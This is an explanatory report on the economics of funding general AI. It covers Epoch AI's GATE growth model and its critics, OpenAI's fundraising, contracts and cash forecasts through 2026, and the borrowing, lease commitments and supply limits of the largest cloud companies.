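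Central bankers already see a much milder version of this. 凤凰网's *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Reuters report, covers the October 2026 meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok. Martins Kazaks, of the European Central Bank's governing council, said AI investment was one of the main reasons for the rising cost of capital. The Bank of Japan cited AI-related demand as one reason for its recent rate increase. Government borrowing also contributes, as the United States, Japan and Germany are borrowing heavily for defence, industry and energy. Spending by the five largest American investors in AI equals only about 0.6% of world output, so 24% would be a far larger shock.

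The supply of capital may not grow to meet demand, either. The IMF expects saving and investment in advanced economies to stay near 22% of GDP for the rest of the decade, according to Haver Analytics, an economic data company. Haver Analytics doubts they will stay that steady, partly because clean energy and electricity grids also need so much capital.

### Why investors proceed in stages

According to Epoch AI's documentation, the planner is certain by default that AI will eventually do every task. Real investors are not, and a wrong guess on this scale would be ruinous. In a later article about how fast companies can add computing power, Epoch AI calls the $25 trillion result dubious. The second phase of Colossus, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion, all of it at risk if the returns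 disappointed. Epoch AI instead expects investors to expand about tenfold at a time and check the returns before going further.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a $1 trillion project will be worth $3 trillion if general AI works and nothing if it doesn't. Investors who see a 30% chance of success expect to get back $0.9 trillion, so they refuse. But suppose a first stage costing $100 billion would show whether the AI works, and the delay would reduce the value of success to $2.7 trillion. If the first stage succeeds, investors spend the remaining $900 billion and gain $1.8 trillion. If it fails, they stop. Their expected gain is

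0.3 × $1.8 trillion − $0.1 trillion = $0.44 trillion

and a project that made no sense as a whole is now attractive. When success is almost certain, waiting becomes the mistake. At a 90% chance, building everything at once has an expected gain of $1.7 trillion, against $1.52 trillion in stages. The two are equal at 75%, so a demonstration that lifted investors' confidence past that point would remove their reason to go slowly.

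In practice, the first stage rarely settles the question completely. *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (2025) studies an investor who learns a little more about a project after each instalment. The method is to work backwards, first deciding when the last instalment would be worthwhile and then using that answer for the one before. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), on companies adopting AI, adds that investing in stages has this kind of value only if the investor can actually stop and the possible loss is limited. Many AI companies have signed long compute commitments, so they may have given up some of their freedom to stop.

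Each stage also takes longer than the last. Epoch AI estimates that a company can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year, but needs one to two years for a $3 billion data centre. Spending $300 billion might require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Every tenfold increase in spending adds roughly a year before investors can see the results. At its recent rate of growth, OpenAI's stock of computing power would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but the longer delays would push that back to about 2035.

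Epoch AI concedes that the delays might be shorter, since xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Investors might also not need to wait for sales if tests of AI systems became good enough at predicting their economic value. A demonstration of general AI would serve as such a test, so it could release money for the next stage before the previous one had paid off.

Investment since 2025 looks more like a series of stages than the planner's leap. If the largest American companies kept doubling their capital expenditure every year, as they were set to do in 2026, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years.

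### The critics and the authors' replies

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised it and recommended publishing it, but asked what happens when nobody acts like the planner. Real companies might invest too little because competitors copy their research, or too much if they are racing for a monopoly that would go to the first to succeed. Golub added that companies don't bear the risks they create for others, such as losing control of weapons, so slower development might be better for society even if it looks like underinvestment. He also doubted that *ρ* should stay fixed, because AI may at first make experts more valuable by doing their routine work, then later supervise or replace them.

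The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were harsher in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Both put the odds of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell suggested that perhaps a quarter of work could be automated without new machinery, and that for growth that fast, AI would have to take over practically all of that quarter within two years. They also objected to the model's use of a single *ρ* for every pair of tasks, which requires the user to know, for example, how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus. Even with the model's most pessimistic settings, they found growth reaching 10% by 2030.

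Benzell mainly objects to how GATE treats saving, which determines how much money there is to invest. In GATE, one imaginary household owns everything and saves the ideal amount. In reality, full automation would move nearly all income from workers to owners of capital, and world saving would depend on what those owners did with it. Governments could also raise or lower saving by running smaller or larger deficits. Benzell would rather let users choose the saving rate. Benzell and Fradkin also point out that competing laboratories duplicate one another's training runs, whereas the planner in GATE pays for each run once. Benzell would divide the training figures by five.

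Some critics think the model is too cautious. In another review for Epoch AI, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that it effectively ignores AI systems that are much faster or better than people. Such systems, he says, might speed up research or find new ways to make chips. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than what Greenblatt considers the middle case.

Potlogea and Ho take these opposite complaints as support for a position in between. They also turned on all the model's optional restraints at once, including one that prevents people from changing jobs when AI takes over their tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. They worry that adding obstacles until the results looked normal would build in the answer they wanted.

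This is a reasonable defence of the growth results, but a weaker one of the $25 trillion figure. Potlogea and Ho don't know why actual investment is so much lower. They suggest future regulation or taxes, the uncertain cost of robots, and conformism, and they accept that investors may see an important flaw in the model. They still conclude that the world is probably investing too little, leaving aside the harm AI might do, but the strength of that conclusion depends on how good the case is that investors are wrong rather than the model.

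### What the model implies about a demonstration

In the default version, a demonstration would change nothing because the planner has no doubts. The version with uncertainty is more useful. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, investors see a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it reaches 100%. When AI passes 50%, they rule out the first possibility. Their confidence in full automation then rises to 45% in the documentation, or to 40% under the paper's rule, which keeps the remaining odds in proportion. They become certain of full automation only when AI passes 80%.

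So by the time general AI is proven in this model, AI can already do most of the world's work. An impressive laboratory result has no effect unless it changes the share of tasks that AI can do. The argument that a demonstration would unlock far more capital assumes nearly the opposite order, in which investors see a convincing system first and the automation comes later.

The two investment figures give a rough estimate of how much removing doubt would raise investment. A planner who sees an even chance that AI gets stuck at 30% of tasks invests 15% of world output, and one who is certain of success invests 24%. The difference is more than $10 trillion a year, although the 15% figure also includes the small effect of spillovers. Certainty raises investment by only 60%, because the doubtful planner already invests about 25 times as much as the largest American companies do.

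Real investors must therefore be far more doubtful than this planner, or something other than doubt is holding them back. GATE cannot show which is true, because it has no companies, prices or profits. A demonstration could release a great deal of money if investors mainly doubt that general AI is possible. But investors who mainly doubt that its owners will make a profit could accept the demonstration completely and still not invest.

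## OpenAI's attempts to raise money on the promise of general AI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began asking investors to fund general AI well before anyone could demonstrate it. Its fundraising tests how much money the prospect alone can attract. The amount depends heavily on whether one counts announced plans, contracts or payments, because a plan may lead to a much smaller contract, which may be paid out over many years.

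| Plan | Announced or reported | Agreed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip venture, February 2024 | Up to $7 trillion | Nothing made public | Nothing made public |
| Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | Oracle contract worth about $300 billion over five years | Builders of the first site had raised about $15 billion by May 2025 |
| Computing deals, November 2025 | $1.4 trillion over eight years | About $610 billion in the four largest cloud contracts | About $15 billion due in 2026 |
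| Share sale, early 2026 | $110 billion | $122 billion | Amazon's $50 billion in full by July |
| Share sale, autumn 2026 | $30 billion, later cut to $20 billion | $11 billion | $11 billion on 6 November |

### From $7 trillion to $600 billion

In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a venture to build chip factories and the power supply for them. The venture might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Global chip sales in 2023 were about $527 billion.

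The people who would have had to build it were unimpressed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said chips keep getting faster, so the world would need fewer of them than such a sum implied. TSMC executives dismissed Altman as a "podcasting bro", according to The New York Times. Altman later said he had never announced a $7 trillion fundraising, and the figure seems to have covered everything all the participants might spend over many years, including land and electricity. The venture never appeared. The amount now looks less absurd as a total for the industry. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* cites estimates of $7 trillion for AI data centres by 2030, but nobody was willing to commit that much in advance to one company's plan.

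The next plan was smaller and had named backers. On 21 January 2025, Altman joined President Trump and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle at the White House to announce Stargate, a company that would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, were to provide the first equity. Elon Musk replied within hours that they didn't have the money.

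Musk was right that no $500 billion fund existed, though a lot of construction followed. Stargate became a name for many separately financed projects. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl raised about $15 billion in debt and equity for the buildings, Oracle agreed to buy the chips, and OpenAI was to rent the computing power from Oracle. Lenders in this arrangement don't need a view on general AI as long as they believe that Oracle and OpenAI will pay their bills for some years.

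*OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reports that by November 2025 OpenAI had agreed to $1.4 trillion of computing deals over eight years. OpenAI published no full breakdown. Its largest disclosed cloud contracts, with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion), Amazon ($38 billion) and the data-centre company CoreWeave ($22 billion), add up to about $610 billion. Much of the rest was in less firm chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The Nvidia deal was a non-binding letter of intent.

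Three months later, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). That is $800 billion less than the earlier figure of $1.4 trillion, mostly because it covers five years instead of eight. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion from 2026 to 2030, so the shorter period accounts for $525 billion of the difference. The true share is larger because the payments rise over time. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a research note for the data company PitchBook, puts the computing that OpenAI has committed to buy at $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028.

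Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much it owes. Rolfes counted about $1.2 trillion of obligations in June 2026 and warned that the published figures overlap. In July The Information put its chip and data-centre commitments at more than $665 billion.

### Suppliers who invest in their own customer

OpenAI paid for part of this with the largest private share sale any company had made. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to provide $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, for a total of $110 billion. By the end of March the total had reached $122 billion, with Microsoft and about two dozen others taking part, and investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion including the new money. SoftBank was to pay in three instalments ending in October.

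Amazon and Nvidia, which provided about two-thirds of the $122 billion, also sell computing to OpenAI. Alongside Amazon's investment, OpenAI agreed to expand their $38 billion cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years. Critics call this *circular financing*, because the supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Tom's Hardware describes a cycle with comparatively little outside revenue.

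The arrangement can make sense for the supplier even if the supplier has modest hopes for the customer. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. At a profit margin of 75%, roughly Nvidia's, those chips cost $2.5 billion to make. The supplier has in effect spent $2.5 billion on shares priced at $10 billion. If the shares turn out to be worth a third of that price, the supplier still comes out ahead, while a pension fund that bought the same shares would lose two-thirds of its money.

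This only works if the supplier could not have sold the chips to somebody else. When chips are scarce, giving them to OpenAI means turning away a buyer with cash, so the shares cost the supplier the full $10 billion. Nvidia was probably closer to this position in 2026, since demand for its chips exceeded supply. Even so, money from suppliers is weaker evidence of belief in general AI than the same amount from investors with nothing to sell. It also concentrates risk, because if OpenAI failed, its suppliers would lose both the value of their shares and a large customer. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lost both loans and customers around 2001, after lending heavily to the young companies that bought their equipment.

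Nvidia's $30 billion share purchase replaced an earlier plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Under the September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia intended to invest the money in steps, as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. (The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, offered OpenAI shares in itself instead of investing in OpenAI. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as it installs AMD chips and AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD's shareholders would then be paying for a good part of OpenAI's chips, in return for a rise in the value of their own shares.

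### The dispute over a government guarantee

Lenders care mainly about default. Under a government guarantee, the state pays if the borrower can't, so lenders charge less interest and lend a larger part of the cost. Cutting the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 9% to 5% would save the borrower $4 billion a year. Taxpayers would carry the risk and get nothing for it unless the government also received shares or a fee.

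At a conference on 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company was looking for a mix of banks, private investors and perhaps government support to finance its chips, and used the word "backstop". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, since other companies would replace any that failed. Friar withdrew the word the same day. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

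Altman made an exception for loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, which OpenAI had discussed and which he regarded as a matter of national supply rather than help for one company. But in a letter to the White House on 27 October, OpenAI had asked for more than his post suggested. It wanted the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres and servers, and to offer grants, loans or guarantees to manufacturers of grid equipment and other parts in short supply. Like a guarantee, a tax credit moves part of the cost of a data centre to the public.

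The episode is some evidence that private money has limits, since a company whose lenders were already convinced would gain little from a guarantee. It also showed that governments, which could in principle provide the very large sums in the economic models, were not ready to do so for a single firm.

### What the contracts treat as proof

The best-known attempt to tie money to general AI is a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and it worked against the investor. Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Under the terms of October 2025, that right would have ended once a panel of independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved general AI. OpenAI expects revenue of $62 billion in 2027, so a favourable ruling at the start of that year would have saved it $12.4 billion by the end. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare success early and Microsoft a reason to dispute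 it. In the general argument, a demonstration brings investors more money, but under this clause it would have stopped the payments to OpenAI's largest early backer.

The older definition, a system able to generate about $100 billion in total profits, had a different weakness. Proof would have depended on a financial forecast, because actual profits would have taken a long time to reach that total. OpenAI forecasts its first cash surplus, $39 billion, in 2030, and at that rate it would pass $100 billion only in 2032.

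Under the agreement of April 2026, which replaced these terms, Microsoft keeps its 20% only until the payments reach $38 billion or 2030 ends. Rolfes estimates that without a limit Microsoft could have received $108 billion to $135 billion by then, so the limit could save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion. In return, Microsoft can be sure that no panel will end the payments early.

Other investors also preferred events that a lawyer could verify. SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in 2025, but under the agreement the amount would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company by the end of the year. This condition concerned ownership, not what the AI could do. OpenAI completed the change in October, and SoftBank paid the rest in December.

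No public contract shows an investor releasing money because somebody had proved that general AI works. The possible exception is Amazon's contract, which included an undisclosed milestone, but Amazon paid in full without saying that OpenAI had reached it.

### Three forecasts in a year

OpenAI's investors could judge the company by its forecasts, which changed quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives three successive versions, from internal documents that The Information obtained. The figures are in billions of dollars, and a minus sign means that more cash leaves the company than comes in. The last row adds up the figures from 2025 until the first surplus.

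| Year | Forecast of early 2025 | Forecast of autumn 2025 | Forecast of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |
| **Cash needed before the first surplus** | **46** | **116** | **226** |

The cash needed roughly doubled with each revision, while the surplus expected in 2030 hardly changed. The documents behind Smith's article, which OpenAI had shown investors in the summer of 2025, forecast revenue of about $200 billion in 2030. Ghaffary reports that by February 2026 the forecast had risen above $280 billion. In these forecasts, an extra $80 billion of sales therefore came with about $80 billion of extra costs in the same year. In terms of the formula in the second section, OpenAI raised its forecast of the amount of AI that buyers would pay for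 and lowered its forecast of the margin.

Most of OpenAI's costs are for computing. It expected to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training. (Rolfes calls the $665 billion cash burn, but that figure doesn't subtract revenue.) In 2025 OpenAI kept 33 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers, below its target of 46 cents, partly because demand was higher than it expected and it had to buy computing at short notice.

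The 2030 forecast that OpenAI has shown investors depends more on selling advertisements and subscriptions than on replacing workers, although the company talks about general AI in public. The Decoder's breakdown attributes about $150 billion of revenue to consumers, $70 billion to ChatGPT for businesses, $47.5 billion to developers who build on OpenAI's models, and $15 billion to devices and other new products. Rolfes reports a target of $100 billion for advertising alone, most of which must be included in the consumer figure for the total to add up. Google took about 17 years to sell that much advertising in a year, and Meta about 15. The forecast sales to businesses and developers total $117.5 billion, which is less than a quarter of 1% of the world's wage bill.

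Friar justifies spending so much by arguing that computing power produces revenue. According to her figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. If the relation were causal, 1% more computing would produce 1% more revenue, and that step of the feedback loop would be strong. But three data points are too few to establish causation, especially since OpenAI also bought more computing because sales were growing, and its models improved over the same years. Friar writes that capital is "committed in tranches against real demand signals", which describes investment in stages but is hard to reconcile with eight-year contracts.

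The forecasts also give a rough idea of how much of the $852 billion valuation depends on what happens after 2030. Rolfes assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year and that OpenAI's free cash flow (what remains after its investments) grows by 3% a year after 2030. To justify the valuation, OpenAI would then need $95 billion to $105 billion of free cash flow in 2030, but it expects $39 billion. On the same assumptions, $39 billion would make the company worth about $560 billion in 2030, or $380 billion in 2026, before subtracting the cash it must first raise and spend. So more than half of the valuation must depend on growth well above 3% after 2030, or on results that beat the plan. Either general AI or a very successful advertising business could provide that growth.

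### Results and listing plans up to December 2026

OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.1 billion, slightly above its forecast. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion that year, which implies an operating loss of about $21 billion. The net loss was about $39 billion, because the rising value of investors' claims on the company counted as a cost. Only about $8 billion in cash left the company, since it paid some of its costs in shares or in computing credits from Microsoft. A forecast of OpenAI's losses can therefore be right by one measure and badly wrong by another.

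OpenAI began 2026 slowly, with first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion and an adjusted operating loss of nearly $7 billion. Its president, Greg Brockman, later acknowledged the slowdown and said that growth picked up after the company released a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, with help from coding and office products. In September several outlets reported *run-rate revenue*, recent revenue scaled up to a year, of $70 billion. In October the figure turned out to be $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that both figures were defensible. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Someone had arrived at $70 billion by converting OpenAI's figure to Anthropic's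 method so that investors could compare the two companies. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reports that shares in AI companies fell on the correction.

Even the lower figure, a run rate of $50 billion, suggests that OpenAI will meet its forecast of $30 billion for 2026. If sales hold at that level to the end of the year, the fourth quarter will bring in $12.5 billion. Added to the first quarter's $5.7 billion, that makes $18.2 billion, so the second and third quarters need only $11.8 billion together, barely more than the first quarter's pace. But losses are growing too. The Financial Times put the third-quarter loss at $13 billion, according to Qué!'s *El Financial Times enfría la ronda de financiación de OpenAI* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026)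 describes reports in early December that growth had stalled after a newer model, GPT-6.2, disappointed.

A stock market listing would give OpenAI access to a much larger pool of money, but the company keeps postponing it. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August Friar told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner. In September Altman ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He gave concern about AI safety as the reason (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). The delay also spared OpenAI from publishing its accounts in a year of heavy losses.

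OpenAI went back to private investors instead, and this time they resisted. In September it sought $30 billion from a share sale that would value it at $1.4 trillion or more. Citing the Financial Times, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that it then lowered its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that investors sent $11 billion on 6 November. By early December OpenAI had extended the deadline for the rest, and one financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest.

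These investors still had some faith in the company, since the $1.25 trillion valuation was 47% higher than the one they had paid in March. But OpenAI could not sell all the shares it offered at that price, even though they made up less than 2% of the company and the investors had seen its models improve all year. Better AI had raised the price that some investors would accept, but it had not produced a rush of new money.

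OpenAI can probably wait a while before raising more money. It started 2026 with about $40 billion in cash. If all of the $122 billion and the $11 billion arrives as cash, it will have about $173 billion to cover the $167 billion it forecasts using from 2026 to 2028. It would still have to find most of the $51 billion it expects to need in 2029, the year before its first forecast surplus.

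## The data-centre spending of the largest technology companies

Other companies build most of the data centres that OpenAI has promised to pay for. The biggest builders are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Meta uses most of what it builds for its own products, and the other four rent large amounts of computing power to customers such as OpenAI.

The capital expenditure of these five companies grew about 35% a year from 2022 to 2025 and was on course to double in 2026. The credit rating agency Moody's published a forecast on 30 November 2026 that covers the five companies and CoreWeave.

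| Year | Capital expenditure | Companies included | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | The five | 0.6% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | The five | 1.2% |
| 2026, forecast | About $755 billion | The five | 2.4% |
| 2026, Moody's forecast | About $800 billion | The five and CoreWeave | 2.5% |
| 2027, Moody's forecast | Over $1 trillion | The five and CoreWeave | About 3% |

The Moody's figures come from 宋 (2026), *穆迪警告：美国六大AI企业2027年支出将突破1万亿美元，风险正流向贷款机构*, which summarises Bloomberg's account of the forecast. None of the totals measures AI spending exactly. Amazon's includes warehouses, and all five companies build abroad as well as in the United States. The years don't quite match, because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May.

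Analysts expect the growth to slow. The data company S&P Global Market Intelligence expects the five companies to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, up from its August estimate of $5.3 trillion (智通财经, *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍*, 2026). If they spend $755 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, they would spend an average of $1.35 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030, which implies growth of about 16% a year. If spending kept doubling every year, the five-year total would be about $23 trillion.

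### From cash to borrowing

Until recently, the five companies paid for nearly all of this out of the cash their businesses earned. Moody's compares the $800 billion of spending in 2026 with $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the twelve months to June. The gap is $156 billion, or about a fifth of the spending. The two periods overlap only partly, and cash flow has been growing, so the actual shortfall for 2026 may be smaller.

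Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle spent more than their operations brought in, and Amazon's shortfall was by far the largest. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, reports that Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the quarter to September, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet fell about $9 billion short. Oracle brought in $23.1 billion and spent $28.5 billion. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, and Meta also had a surplus, though it had shrunk by more than half, according to Gibson (2026), in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*.

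The gap is likely to last. After the companies reported results in October, analysts raised their forecasts for the financial years 2026 to 2028 by $189 billion for capital expenditure but only $102 billion for operating cash flow. They now expect capital expenditure to use up all the operating cash flow of those three years. They expect the five companies' combined *net debt* (debt minus cash) to be $311 billion in 2027 and $285 billion in 2028, double their August forecast for 2028.

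S&P Global Ratings, a separate part of the same group, is slightly more pessimistic. It expects all five companies and SpaceX to spend more than their operations bring in during 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). It generally assumes in its models that revenue will grow faster and spending will grow more slowly in 2028. If the revenue came a year or two late, the companies would have to borrow for longer or build less.

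So far, the large cloud companies' earnings have roughly kept pace with their debts. *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that these companies have added $365 billion of debt since late 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. The added debt is only slightly larger than the increase in yearly earnings, so it should be manageable.

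### How they raise the money

Most of the borrowing is in bonds. From January to the end of November 2026, Amazon issued about $63 billion of them, Alphabet $45 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, according to CFi.CN. Microsoft announced another $25 billion in early November, at interest rates from 4.85% to 6.35%, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026).

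These companies now take up a large part of the bond market. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a November report by the US Federal Reserve on risks to the financial system. By October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt's share of new investment-grade bonds (those rating agencies consider fairly safe) from companies outside finance rose from under 6% to about 31%. Many funds limit how much they will lend to one industry, so the technology companies will probably have to offer higher interest at some point to attract other buyers.

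Amazon has arranged a credit line of up to about $80 billion to pay for equipment, which it can draw on between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028. The money counts as debt only once Amazon borrows it.

For years, large technology companies used spare cash to buy back their own shares, but some are now selling shares. Oracle has sold $20 billion of shares and announced a further $10 billion. Meta has sold $35 billion under a plan that allows for $60 billion, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

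When technology companies lease data centres, the developers who build them do the borrowing. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of the developers' debt.

Suppliers also help customers borrow. ServerNews reports that Broadcom has lent Anthropic $42 billion for infrastructure, including Broadcom's own chips. Other suppliers give *residual value guarantees*, promises that equipment will be worth a certain amount on a certain date. Suppose a lender accepts $10 billion of chips as security because a chip maker guarantees that they will be worth $4 billion in three years. If they then sell for only $1 billion, the chip maker owes the other $3 billion. The guarantee makes the loan cheaper, but the chip maker has to pay out when demand for its products is weak.

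### Commitments outside the debt figures

The five companies had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026 by Moody's measure. They had also promised to spend another $2.8 trillion, most of which that measure leaves out. 杨, in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*, gives the breakdown from an earlier Moody's report:

| Commitment | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leases on data centres not yet in use | $662 billion | Over $1 trillion |
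| Contracts to buy goods and services | $528 billion | $1.57 trillion |
| Guarantees | $51 billion | $137 billion |
| **Total** | **About $1.2 trillion** | **About $2.8 trillion** |

In 2023 the total was $350 billion. The companies follow American accounting rules, under which a lease becomes a liability only when the tenant can start using the building.

The Federal Reserve's count is higher, at over $3 trillion, because it adds Nvidia and Broadcom to the five. The Fed warns that these sums are not directly comparable with debt because they are not discounted to present value. A lease costing $10 billion a year for 15 years counts as $150 billion, but its present value at a 6% discount rate is $97 billion. The companies may also never have to pay some of these sums, such as guarantees on chips that keep their value.

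S&P Global thinks the largest technology companies probably have more AI-linked liabilities than anyone has identified, although its lead analyst for the sector saw no need to change their ratings (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*).

### Who loses if demand disappoints

Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have $2.5 trillion of unfilled orders from cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which S&P Global Market Intelligence describes as loss-making, account for 40% of that, or about $1 trillion. If either stopped paying, the cloud companies would still have to pay their landlords and chip suppliers.

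Suppose a developer builds a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion of its own money, $2 billion of junior debt and $6 billion of senior debt, which has to be repaid first. Microsoft signs a 15-year lease and rents the computing power to an AI company, which then goes bankrupt. Microsoft must keep paying the rent, so its shareholders bear the loss and the developer's lenders lose nothing.

Suppose the tenant is a small cloud company that goes bankrupt too, and the data centre sells for only $5 billion. The developer loses its $2 billion, the junior lenders lose everything they lent, and the senior lenders lose $1 billion. A lender's safety therefore depends less on the building than on who signed the lease, how long it runs, and what right the tenant has to leave.

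Lenders already distinguish sharply between strong and weak borrowers. ServerNews reports that the yield on CoreWeave bonds paying 9.67% interest has jumped to 15%. If those bonds had five years left, they would now sell for about 82 cents per dollar of principal.

Moody's thinks most of the large companies can carry more debt, and expects more of the risk to move to the banks, private credit funds and others who finance data centres. According to the Federal Reserve, the largest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and electricity companies, including loans unrelated to AI. Pension funds and insurers hold much of the remaining risk, so some of any losses would fall on people who never chose to invest in AI.

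The chain of claims could also worsen a fall in prices. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that selling could accelerate once sentiment changed because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Some private lenders are already under strain. Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report, says that investors have been withdrawing more money than they put into *business development companies*, funds that lend to smaller firms, and that the funds are limiting withdrawals.

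### What money cannot quickly buy

Even with unlimited credit, the companies could not build data centres as fast as they want. Moody's expects demand for computing power to hold up in 2027, but expects shortages of chips and electricity to make construction in the United States slower and more expensive.

A company can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but the world's output for the next year or two depends mostly on existing factories. AI chips also need fast memory, and the only large manufacturers that supply it are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

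A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. Before connecting one, the local electricity company has to check that its lines and substations can carry the load, and often has to build new ones, which requires land and permits. Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, but then they need gas turbines. A few manufacturers make most of the world's large turbines, largely to order, and they are wary of expanding because earlier booms left them with too many factories. Both large turbines and large transformers have waiting lists.

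Builders also need electricians, whose apprenticeships in the United States typically take four or five years. Higher pay attracts more electricians right away, but mostly from other building sites.

A single determined company can get around many of these limits, as xAI did with Colossus. But it does so by taking equipment and workers that other companies would have used, so the companies cannot all do it at once.

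When supply responds slowly, extra capital pushes up prices before it adds much capacity. Let *e* be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If buyers multiply their total spending by *k*, then

output rises by a factor of *k*^(*e*/(1+*e*)), and the price by a factor of *k*^(1/(1+*e*))

Doubling total spending therefore has these effects:

| Elasticity of supply, *e* | Output | Price |
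|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.15 times | 1.74 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| 3 | 1.68 times | 1.19 times |

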